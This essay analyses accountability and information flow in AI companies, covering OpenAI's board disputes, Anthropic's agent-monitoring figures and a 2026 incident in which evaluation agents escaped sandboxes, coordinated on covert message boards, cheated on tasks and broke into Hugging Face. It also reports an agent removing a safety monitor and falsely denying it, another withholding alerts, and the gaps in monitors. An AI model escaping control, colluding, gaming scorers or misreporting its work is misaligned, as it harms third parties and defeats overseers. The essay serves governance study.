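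An executive may have a stronger motive not to ask. Suppose a model might have a dangerous fault. If she asks and learns of it, she has to delay the launch and lose 20 units, because launching knowingly would ruin her. If she doesn't ask and the fault exists, it does 100 units of harm, but she bears only 10 and outsiders bear the rest. She is better off not asking, however likely the fault is, although asking would save 80 units overall if the fault exists. Her incentive changes only when she bears more than a fifth of the harm. The law can increase her share by refusing to accept ignorance as an excuse. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a person who believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it can count as knowing it.

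Outsiders can rarely establish that someone preferred not to know. In May 2024 the public learned that departing employees could lose their vested shares under OpenAI's exit documents if they would not promise never to criticise the company. Altman wrote that he had not known about this and should have. Kelsey Piper then reported in Vox that his signature was on company documents granting these powers. The signature does not prove that he had read the clause. If he hadn't, outsiders can't tell from it whether he avoided reading the clause or missed it among the many papers a busy executive signs.

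### What OpenAI's board did not know

In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI's chief executive reported to an uninformed board. The board belonged to a nonprofit and controlled the company that built the models. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, told the court that the board's mandate was to oversee this company and that its main way of doing so "was being called into question", according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

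OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. She said this did not surprise her because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things" and had come to believe that Altman was not motivated to help it oversee the company. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that her testimony also covered other major developments. McCauley also testified that Altman had not informed the board. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said the entire board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release without any board communication.

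None of these witnesses is neutral. Toner and McCauley voted to dismiss Altman. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. But they agree on the main fact. "The board" is slightly misleading, though, because Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever were also directors and presumably knew. The outside directors heard nothing, so having executives on a board does not guarantee that the other members learn what the executives know.

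OpenAI's fullest reply came in a 2024 Economist article by Bret Taylor, the board's new chair, and Larry Summers, another new director. They rejected the former directors' account and pointed out that ChatGPT had begun as a research project. It ran on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This does not contradict Toner's claim that nobody told her, but it explains why the launch may have seemed too minor to report to the board, which would make it a good example of structural secrecy.

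A duty to report major decisions might therefore not have been enough. Anthropic has a separate trust that helps choose its directors, and TIME reports that the trust receives advance notice of actions that "could significantly alter the corporation or its business". Someone at Anthropic still has to judge which actions are significant. Under the same rule, OpenAI might well have decided in November 2022 that ChatGPT, a chat window for an existing model, was not significant enough to report. A duty to report every public release would have been easier to follow and would have left less room for dispute.

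The claims about safety reviews are more serious. Toner said on The TED AI Show in May 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could not tell how well they were working. Murati testified that Altman had been untruthful about whether a new model needed to go before the Deployment Safety Board, according to Particle News' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made the same allegation about GPT-4 Turbo and asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume it was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct. His answer was about a board's duties and is not evidence of what Altman did.

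Molo asked Altman in cross-examination whether he had misled people in business. "I do not think so," Altman answered, according to DW. The Mendocino Voice reports that Molo then named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman had already told the court that he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. His general denial leaves open what he told Murati about the model.

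Telling a board something false about a safety review does more damage than not telling it about a launch. Toner could learn about ChatGPT from Twitter, but a director who wrongly believes that a safety review has taken place, or that the rules do not require one, has no reason to look further.

After the dismissal, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. WilmerHale found that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024). It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct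 had not made his removal necessary. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) reports that Taylor told reporters the old directors had acted in good faith and had not foreseen some of the instability that followed.

These findings mainly concern why the board dismissed Altman and whether it was entitled to, though people often cite them as if they had settled whether he kept the board informed. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive because of what he leaves out, even if no product is unsafe. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that the former directors said they acted because of a pattern of behaviour related to his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. That is compatible with WilmerHale's finding. Zilis testified that her greatest concern was that the firm had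 not told the public what really happened. Without the full report, outsiders cannot check whether she is right.

The directors also had trouble finding things out for themselves. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the outside directors, that most of its screenshots came from Murati, and that he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved. The directors had thus stopped relying on Altman for information, but now relied on two other executives. According to OpenAI's summary, they then acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Within days Murati wanted Altman back, and she testified that the board had not followed a process that could be trusted.

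OpenAI's outside directors had difficulty staying informed because almost everything they heard came through the man they were supposed to supervise. Information loss that compounds from rank to rank explains little of this, since only one person stood between them and the company. No one has suggested that OpenAI kept the launch from them for security reasons.

### When the subordinate is an AI agent

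AI agents now do much of the work that executives would once have asked an engineer about. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes regular measurements of how much of this work AI does and how well people oversee it. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The company's model, Claude, "led" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

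Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from Slack messages and other work records, so its executives rely partly on Claude to learn how much they depend on it. The 26% could still be accurate, but if the models overrated or underrated their own contribution, executives would not notice the error unless people independently rated a sample of the same work.

An agent is in some ways easier to supervise than an employee, because it leaves a record of what it did and the company can rerun the same situation a hundred times. At Anthropic, an automated monitor checks every agent action before it takes effect. In August it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 700 a day.

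People cannot read so many records. A second system examines agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. The other 99,950 may well be harmless, so it would be unfair to compare this filtering with a manager who passes on 80% of what matters. But suppose that 20 of the flagged transcripts are serious and that each has an 80% chance of being ranked in the top 50 by the automated review. On average, four serious transcripts a week would then never reach a person. If staff read another 50 transcripts chosen at random from the rejected ones, they would have only about a 0.2% chance of finding any of the four. They would do better to plant transcripts of known misbehaviour among those under review and count how many are passed on to them.

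Adding a second monitor helps less if it is a copy of the first, because both may miss the same cases. Two independent monitors that each miss 20% of serious cases together miss 4%, but two copies of the same model could still miss close to 20%. Downs's advice to use more than one channel has the same weakness with human staff, though colleagues at least differ in training and temperament. Human reviewers are also scarce. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at the company.

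In a much simpler failure at OpenAI on 3 October 2026, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent was told to review a Slack channel without sending any messages. After going through 82 messages and working on repairs, it did not send an internal alert about potentially misaligned behaviour, because its reasoning treated the alert as a forbidden message. This account comes from Business Today, which drew on a post by the OpenAI safety researcher Marcus Williams. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, describes the agent as suppressing automatic security alerts, which would be worse than failing to send one.

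A human assistant told to stay off Slack would probably still report a fire, because she understands the purpose of the instruction and would expect to get in trouble for staying silent. Officials in Downs's account also respond to personal consequences, softening their reports to protect their careers. An AI agent has no career, so a company can't use promotion decisions to discourage it from staying silent. The company can instead exempt safety alerts from every other instruction and send them by a route the agent doesn't control.

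Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a safety monitor while copying existing code. When someone asked, the agent wrongly denied removing it. OpenAI said that in both cases the agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but had read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. It did not yet have a satisfying explanation and was testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so. If they do, the agents are more like Weber's officials than Vaughan's managers, and clearer instructions will not be enough. Two incidents can't settle this, but they show that an agent's own account of its work is poor evidence unless someone has compared it with the log.

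### The case for compartments

An AI company should still not let everyone see everything. Its model weights are files, and a thief who copies them can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. The company cannot get the copy back. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways of attacking weights, some of which rely on insiders. They recommended keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access.

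Training methods are even harder to protect because an employee can remember them and take them elsewhere. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early the previous year and stolen details from employees' discussions of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board about the theft but not the public.

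An example with invented numbers shows how much compartments reduce the risk of leaks. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. If 1,000 people know it, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. If 50 people know it, the chance is 4.9%. That difference is a strong reason to keep a training method from most of the company, but telling a board of nine as well only raises the chance from 4.9% to 5.7%. Most of the protection comes from excluding the hundreds of colleagues who don't need to know, so a company gains very little by also excluding the few people whose job is to check.

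Informing directors may be riskier than this suggests, since they have other jobs and sometimes ties to rivals. That is a reason to exclude a particular director from a particular subject, as long as the other directors know about the exclusion. It would not have justified leaving all of OpenAI's outside directors to learn about ChatGPT from Twitter.

### Whose secret is it?

Weber complained that officials use a real need for secrecy to justify keeping secrets that benefit only themselves. To tell the two apart inside an AI company, one can ask what the excluded person could do with the information. An engineer with a copy of the weights could sell them, so restricting access protects the company. A head of safety who learns that an evaluation failed could delay the launch, so withholding the result protects the product team's schedule but harms the company.

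Many secrets combine details that need protecting with facts that overseers need, and the two can often be separated. An evaluator needs to question a model, and perhaps to train modified versions of it, and can do both on a secure system without taking the weights away. A director can learn that a new training method has made the model harder to monitor without learning the details of the method. When a team says it can't describe a risk without revealing the method, someone outside the team who has clearance for the method should judge whether that is true.

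Anthropic's dealings with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, show how hard the mixed cases can be. Anthropic gave METR's researchers internal data and interviews so they could judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

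Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his reasons, which are that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The first reason protects Anthropic, while the second would protect everyone if faster development is as dangerous as he thinks. Both reasons support the same redactions, so an outsider cannot tell how much each one counted. Still, the people doing the checking saw the evidence, and readers know that something is missing, whereas OpenAI's outside directors in November 2022 did not know that they were missing information.

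A unit inside a company could work under similar terms, keeping its methods from other teams as long as the company's leaders and reviewers know about the restriction and someone outside the unit can lift it. Units should share reports of failed tests, skipped reviews and disabled monitors by default, because the unit that wants to withhold such a report is usually the one it would embarrass. If some details would help an attacker, security staff can remove them before the report circulates, but the head of the unit should not decide which details those are.

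## What makes a decision unaccountable

A head of safety who hears about a failed test in time still can't answer for the launch if she has no power to delay it. Sharing information more widely therefore solves only part of the problem.

### Four conditions and five failures

A decision has an accountable owner if one person meets four conditions together:

- she has the right to make the decision;
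- she learns what she needs to know while there is still time to act;
- she has the means to carry the decision out, such as staff, a password or a switch;
- she has to explain the outcome afterwards to someone who can impose consequences.

An accountability gap is a consequential decision for which nobody meets all four.

Each missing condition causes a different failure. Suppose again that a model under evaluation opens an unplanned network connection at night. If the engineer on shift sees the alert and could cut the connection but has no right to, it stays open while she phones for permission. If the vice president has the right but the alert goes to an inbox she reads in the morning, the decision comes too late. If the head of security has the right and sees the alert at once, but only the infrastructure team has the password, nobody awake can carry out his order. And if the engineer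 has the right, the alert and the password, but nobody will ever ask what she did, the company depends on her conscience. She may well act properly, but if she doesn't, nobody will find out and the same thing can happen the next night.

These failures need different repairs. More training will not help an engineer who lacks a password.

A fifth failure occurs when two units each assume that the other is in charge. In 1994 two American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing the 26 people on board. Both pilots had to identify the helicopters, but the second could not see them clearly and reported only that there were two. Each assumed that the other had identified them correctly, as Carroll (2004) recounts in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*. In an AI company, the security and evaluation teams might both have the right to stop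 a run, receive the alert and know the password. Both teams are accountable for the decision on paper, yet the run continues because each expects the other to stop it. To find this failure, someone has to ask each team separately who is in charge.

One person can meet all four conditions under the separation of powers that Fama and Jensen recommend, because someone else can still approve her plans or judge her performance. The duty to answer even requires a second person, since nobody can hold herself to account.

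### Many hands

Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) describes a related difficulty in government, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to each decision that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected the two usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone together, and argued for judging each person's own part.

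An accountability gap is different because it exists before anything goes wrong and doesn't require many people. Forty people can contribute to a release without creating a gap if one executive meets the four conditions. The case of the engineer without a password is a gap even if no one else is involved.

The two problems often occur together, as in the first of three invented cases. Evaluators test a model and find it safe enough to release. Customers on a trial complain that it refuses harmless questions, so a training team adjusts it. The company requires new tests for a "new model", and for any update that raises the score on a set of dangerous tasks by more than 5%. The team makes four updates, each raising the score by 4%. The released model scores 17% higher than the one the evaluators tested, but nobody has broken a rule. The evaluators know the old model, the training team knows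 the changes but has no say over the release, and the executive who approves the release relies on a report about the old model.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, holds people morally responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have," because if it excuses one member of the training team, it excuses all the others, and nobody is responsible. Ignorance doesn't excuse an executive who could not have foreseen a particular mistake but should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Whoever wrote the 5% rule isn't excused by ignorance either, because they should have known that small changes add up.

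Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. A hundred people may have contributed to "the harm from the release", but very few could have ordered new tests after the fourth update.

Even so, Thompson accepts that an organisation often does more harm than its members can fairly be blamed for. The people who knew about a flaw in the organisation may not have been the ones with the power to fix it. He therefore proposes appointing overseers in advance to watch for such flaws and answer for any they miss. Overseers should be independent and well informed, but these aims conflict, because they learn a lot from friends inside the organisation and will find it hard to judge those friends severely. Thompson illustrates the proposal with three well-known disasters, but he offers these as sketches, so they can't establish that overseers would have prevented any of the disasters.

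### Machines that act on their own

In the second invented case, an engineer asks an AI agent to speed up some slow software tests. The agent finds that the tests are waiting for a shared database and asks another team's agent to make the database faster. The second agent does so by switching off the log of who reads the data, a change that no person ordered. For two days, nobody can tell who has read the data.

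In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that nobody can justly be blamed for some of the things done by machines that keep learning in use. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives. The maker of such a machine loses both the knowledge and the control. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. With software agents, the maker may also not hear of a fault until much later. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

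The weak step in the argument is inferring that nobody is responsible for an act because nobody could have predicted it. Matthias himself writes that a machine that learns by trial and error is bound to make errors. Anyone who deploys one therefore knows that errors will happen, though not which ones, and by Thompson's standard that is enough to make them responsible. In a footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a self-learning lift without a proper warning, but he calls this a different point and adds that there might have been no safe lift to sell instead.

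Inside an AI company, that different point is usually the one that matters. Someone gave the second agent permission to change the database's settings and could have withheld it, though the tests would have been slower. Matthias also counts supervision as impossible when it costs too much, but a manager who decides not to pay for supervision can answer for that decision.

Matthias may still be right that blame is unfair for acts so strange that no competent person would have expected anything like them. But a manager can owe an account of an accident that was not her fault.

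It would be fair to make the engineer who started the first agent answer for the missing log if she could see what the second agent was doing and stop it. Otherwise, the person who granted the permission is a better choice. The second agent had the information and the means to act, but it can't be the accountable owner because it has nothing to lose if its explanation is poor.

### What the rules leave out

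The engineer's company presumably had rules about who may delete data and who may grant access to it, but none about agents that switch off logs. Economists found the same problem in contracts. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguish specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything it leaves out. In their theory, the owner of an asset holds the residual rights over it. For example, if a publisher wants a second print run that the contract does not mention, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print it.

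*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant that moves next to a coal mine and signs a contract for many years of pure coal. Coal can contain many impurities, and the contract doesn't cover all of them. Ten years later the mine starts delivering coal with a lot of ash, which is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn. The mine's owner may be within her rights, and can charge the power plant a high price for cleaner coal.

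A company's internal rules are incomplete in the same way. They sort events into categories, such as new models, minor updates and security incidents, and make someone responsible for each. When an event fits none of the categories, no rule assigns the decision to anyone. Adding categories makes such events rarer but also creates more boundaries to argue about.

Formally, the board holds any decision right it has not given away, so every decision inside a company has an owner. But the board does not know that the log is off. In practice, the right to decide falls to whoever controls the machine, and that person may not realise that she has made a decision.

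Using a contractor complicates this further. In the third invented case, a developer hires a firm to find out whether a model can break into computer networks. The contract lists 40 tests, a price and a date for the report, but has no clause for what happens on the third night, when the model gets out of the test network and starts probing a stranger's server. By Grossman and Hart's reasoning, the developer decides what happens to its model and the contractor decides what happens to its own machines. The developer can cut the model off if it runs on the developer's servers, but can only ask the contractor to stop it if the contractor has a copy. Grossman and Hart would treat a contractor who works entirely with the developer's equipment much like an employee, regardless of his title in the contract.

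They also note that the right to audit is sometimes a residual right. A developer that forgot to include log access in the contract may have no right to see the logs. It would have to answer to the server's owner for the attack, despite having had neither the information nor the means to stop it. The contractor would have had both, but expected the developer to be watching its own model.

In Grossman and Hart's model, the two parties would renegotiate and always reach an efficient bargain, because both see what the contract left out and bargaining costs nothing. The loss occurs before they renegotiate, because a party without residual rights has less reason to invest in the relationship. Neither assumption about bargaining holds at three in the morning, and the owner of the server has no part in the bargain.

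### The case for naming someone

The three cases suggest an argument for deciding in advance who holds the residual right:

1. Doing nothing is also a decision.
2. No list of rules foresees every case.
3. So someone must hold the right to decide the cases that the rules leave out.
4. So that person must hear about events that fit no category.

Inaction can be a decision even when nobody knew there was anything to decide. If a run continues when nobody responds to an alert, someone chose that default.

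Aviation provides good evidence that rules cannot foresee everything, because it plans for failure more carefully than most industries. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer 2009) describes a Boeing 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982 after flying through volcanic ash. The industry had considered losing all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. A final clause giving all other decisions to a named person would make a company's rules complete, but it would do so by assigning the residual right, which supports the argument.

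### One owner or several?

Landau disputed the idea that each job should belong to only one unit. His 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* opens with an airliner that landed safely with a damaged rudder. The aircraft had enough redundancy for the pilot to compensate with its other features, and Landau argued that public agencies need redundancy too. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he argued that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors. He warned that managers who cut duplication too early would get false economy and a "ritual" of control.

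Downer explains that if a part fails once in 10,000 uses, two independent parts will both fail only once in 100 million. But parts, like AI monitors, are often not independent. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) distinguishes between failures that spread from one part to another and failures with a common outside cause. Volcanic ash was a common outside cause. A failure spread in 1989, when the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded and its fragments cut all three of the hydraulic systems that were supposed to back one another up. People can also make parts fail together. On one Lockheed airliner, the same staff serviced all three engines and left the oil seals out of each.

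Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. Downer describes two of Sagan's reasons. People who share a task may each leave it to the others, which Sagan calls social shirking. They may also take more risks because they feel safer.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, tested how much this conclusion depends on Sagan's numbers. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each extra guard. If an attack succeeds only when every guard fails, a force of n guards who are each effective with probability p stops it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

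| Guards | Sagan's assumption | Bunn's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

A second guard helps under both assumptions. Beyond that, whether more guards help depends on how strongly people shirk, and Bunn says no public data can settle this. He suggests measuring shirking in mock attacks, although guards who know about a test probably shirk less. An AI company could send its teams false alerts without warning and count how often nobody responds.

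Landau and Sagan disagree less than it seems. The benefits Landau describes come from having several people who can notice an error and act on it, while shirking comes from having several people share one duty. A company can therefore let anyone on shift stop a run and still name one person who must decide whether it continues and who answers for the result. This will cause some false alarms. If each of five people has a 1% chance of wrongly stopping a run on a given night, the company loses about one night in 20, which is reasonable if a breach would be far worse.

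The conventional view in public administration is also that there should be a single line of command. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* traces this view to Herman Finer, who defended it against Carl Friedrich in the early 1940s.

### Hearing about the odd cases

The person with the residual right can't use it on cases she never hears about. But staff may not recognise an event that fits no category, because people naturally put it in the nearest one. The airlines had even trained their pilots to do this. So staff should report events that clearly fit no category, and also any case where two people disagree about the category or someone has to argue that a change is "minor".

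If 50 teams each sent the owner two such reports a week and each report took her 15 minutes, she would spend 25 hours a week on them. She would need deputies and would have to turn recurring cases into ordinary rules.

Some vagueness in the rules may be useful, since people deal well with problems that designers didn't expect. Downer mentions Apollo 13, whose crew improvised repairs that no rulebook could have covered. They needed freedom to decide what to do, but this didn't require any vagueness about who was in charge, and the mission had a flight director throughout.

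Giving one person residual rights can discourage initiative in others. Grossman and Hart point out that the holder cannot promise to step in only when it is useful, because nobody can list those occasions beforehand. In Hart's example, the manager of a coal mine has less reason to think of improvements after a power plant buys the mine, because her new boss can veto them and take some of the gains. A researcher who needs permission for everything the rules don't mention will also try fewer things. Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation, which lets staff act first, limits this loss of initiative when a step is easy to undo. Switching off an access log can't be fully undone, because nobody can recover the entries it would have recorded.

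### The risk of naming a scapegoat

A company that names an owner for a decision also has someone to blame. Thompson warns that organisations may punish people who could not have prevented the harm, or let leaders "take responsibility" without facing consequences. Junior employees are more at risk of such punishment, while chief executives are more likely to avoid consequences.

The four conditions offer some protection against both. An executive who had everything she needed does not fulfil her duty by apologising. An employee who was named owner but had no password was never the accountable owner, and whoever named her should explain why she had none. This defence is much easier to make before an incident than after, so a named owner should be able to state in writing that she lacks the information or the means, and to refuse the role until she has them.

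Avoiding names altogether can also leave an account incomplete. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame, saying that it wanted to give the fullest account and identify lessons. Thompson finds this puzzling, since a full account would seem to include who made which mistakes. One of the commission's chairs later said that a list of culprits would have "blown the commission apart", which is a more likely reason. A company that investigates itself has a similar reason to leave out names, because it might have to name the people who ordered the investigation.

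## Who knew and who could stop it in the incidents of 2026

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble at least three times before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published that August, gives enough dates to ask whether anyone at each point had the right to decide, the information and means to act, and the duty to answer for the result.

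Most of the agents involved were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, and agents that faced one of these often looked for a way to cheat. They got out through flaws in an internal server that supplied them with software, then used passwords that other people had left exposed online.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
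|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Exchanged messages through the software server and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the server; scanned the research network | Traced an alert to ExploitGym; advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server | Found the administrator access; took the server offline and rebuilt it |
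| 7 July | – | Resumed cyber evaluations |
| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again; built a new message board | Did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect it |
| 17 July | – | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–21 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure | Stopped ExploitGym; linked the agents to the breach; disclosed it |

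### A sighting in May

The team that noticed the messages in late May had some of the information it needed. OpenAI's account of that month leaves out which team it was and what it did next, so outsiders can't tell whether the team had the right or the means to stop anything.

Probably nobody at OpenAI was required to explain why the run continued. The company later said it had treated misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, "largely as a research question", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Under that practice, a team that sees agents cooperating in an unexpected way does its job by studying them. This is an inference from the company's general practice, since OpenAI has not described the team's reasoning.

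Leaving the message board open also affected the models. The agents that built a new board in July had trained during the weeks the old one was available. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some agents for cooperating through improvised channels, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one training run. Unlike an ordinary computer system, a model in training can learn to rely on a fault that is left unrepaired.

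### The advice of 27 June

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert because something was scanning the research network for open connections. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the software server to post messages to one another and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

If the on-call staff could only give advice, someone else held the decision right, and OpenAI did not name that person in its account of that day. If the staff could have stopped the run themselves, they had the right and used it badly. OpenAI probably had the means to stop it, because responders stopped ExploitGym runs three weeks later, but doing so may have been slow. In August OpenAI was still developing a tool to find and halt evaluations across the company.

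It is harder to judge what the on-call staff knew. On 27 June they saw agents scanning a network during a hacking test with some safeguards deliberately switched off, which could easily have looked like the test working as planned. The agents had gained administrator access to the server the evening before, but the staff seem to have discovered this only on 5 July. OpenAI has since acknowledged that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents.

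However, the responders already knew that agents in separate sandboxes were communicating through the server, bypassing the barriers between them. That was enough to show that isolation had failed, whether or not they could have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face. Even a small chance of a breach would have justified losing a night of testing.

### From shutdown to restart

The response on 5 July was much better. The server had failed under the agents' traffic late the night before, and responders found an unauthorised user and other signs of administrator access. They took the server offline the same day. Whoever ordered the shutdown evidently had the information, authority and means to do it. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server's software.

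Staff repaired the server by removing a shared password, blocking the routes the agents had used and restricting what agents could request. These changes did not address the impossible tasks or what the agents had learned in training.

According to OpenAI, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' messages were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at that time. But its responders had identified the board eight days earlier. Either nobody told these leaders about the board, or whoever told them did not make clear why it mattered.

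The existence of the board was general knowledge in Jensen and Meckling's sense, since one line in an email could have conveyed it. Its significance was much harder to convey, because that required understanding what hundreds of cooperating agents might do. A company can be forgiven for failing to foresee that, but the leaders of incident response should have known what their own responders had found. OpenAI's statement also leaves open what the heads of research and the managers in charge of the evaluation knew.

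Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's account of that day covers the restart in one short sentence and does not name who approved it. About 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, an agent got through it to the internet. A new message board appeared 16 hours later.

Of all the decisions in the timeline, the restart looks most like an accountability gap. On 27 June the run would continue unless someone intervened, but on 7 July someone had to restart testing. That person needed to know about both the server repairs and the agents' behaviour, and the leaders of incident response did not grasp the significance of the behaviour. OpenAI's August plan lists "approving restoration" among the decision rights it intends to clarify, which suggests that nobody clearly held this right in July. But a manager may have approved the restart with all the facts, and OpenAI may have left her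 out of a technical report. In that case she owned the decision and misjudged the risk, so naming an owner would not have prevented the restart.

Schedule pressure may have played a part. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that two employees were worried about poor monitoring and that executives had told them tests needed to move as quickly as possible.

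### Eleven days without information

From 8 to 19 July, nobody at OpenAI appears to have known what the agents were doing, so it made little difference who had the right to stop them. The company already monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had focused much more on agents that write code for its staff than on research runs such as this one.

Spot checks by people might have caught this misbehaviour, which was far more common than the rare cases for which random checks are useless. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents in this period and that roughly 1,200 used the new message board. If the total was 30,000, 4% of the agents used it, and a random sample of 50 transcripts would have had an 87% chance of including at least one from these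 agents. The transcripts were extremely long, so a reader might still have missed the relevant page.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data was safe. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were involved until a week after the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

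At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity on the software server. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool. Responders could stop a run, but they could not tell from the alert which evaluation was responsible and had to find it first, so the delay does not necessarily mean they were slow to act.

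They found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, when credentials the agents had collected turned out to match ones Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI disclosed the incident the next day. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the internal model family was shut down, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. Whoever ordered the shutdown did not have a complete list of where the models were running.

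Sam Altman said he learned how serious the incident was from a staff member's message, which called it unlike anything the sender had seen in their career. He then moved a quarter of the product engineers to safety work, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). As chief executive, he had the authority and the means to act on a large scale once he had the information.

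### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. The three spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

They found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Within hours of building the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of their tasks. But they believed the automated scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify cheats, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built such a check.

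Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. They divided the work and the authority over it among themselves, with no role for any person. One agent issued about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the group adopted terms such as "owner", "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP".

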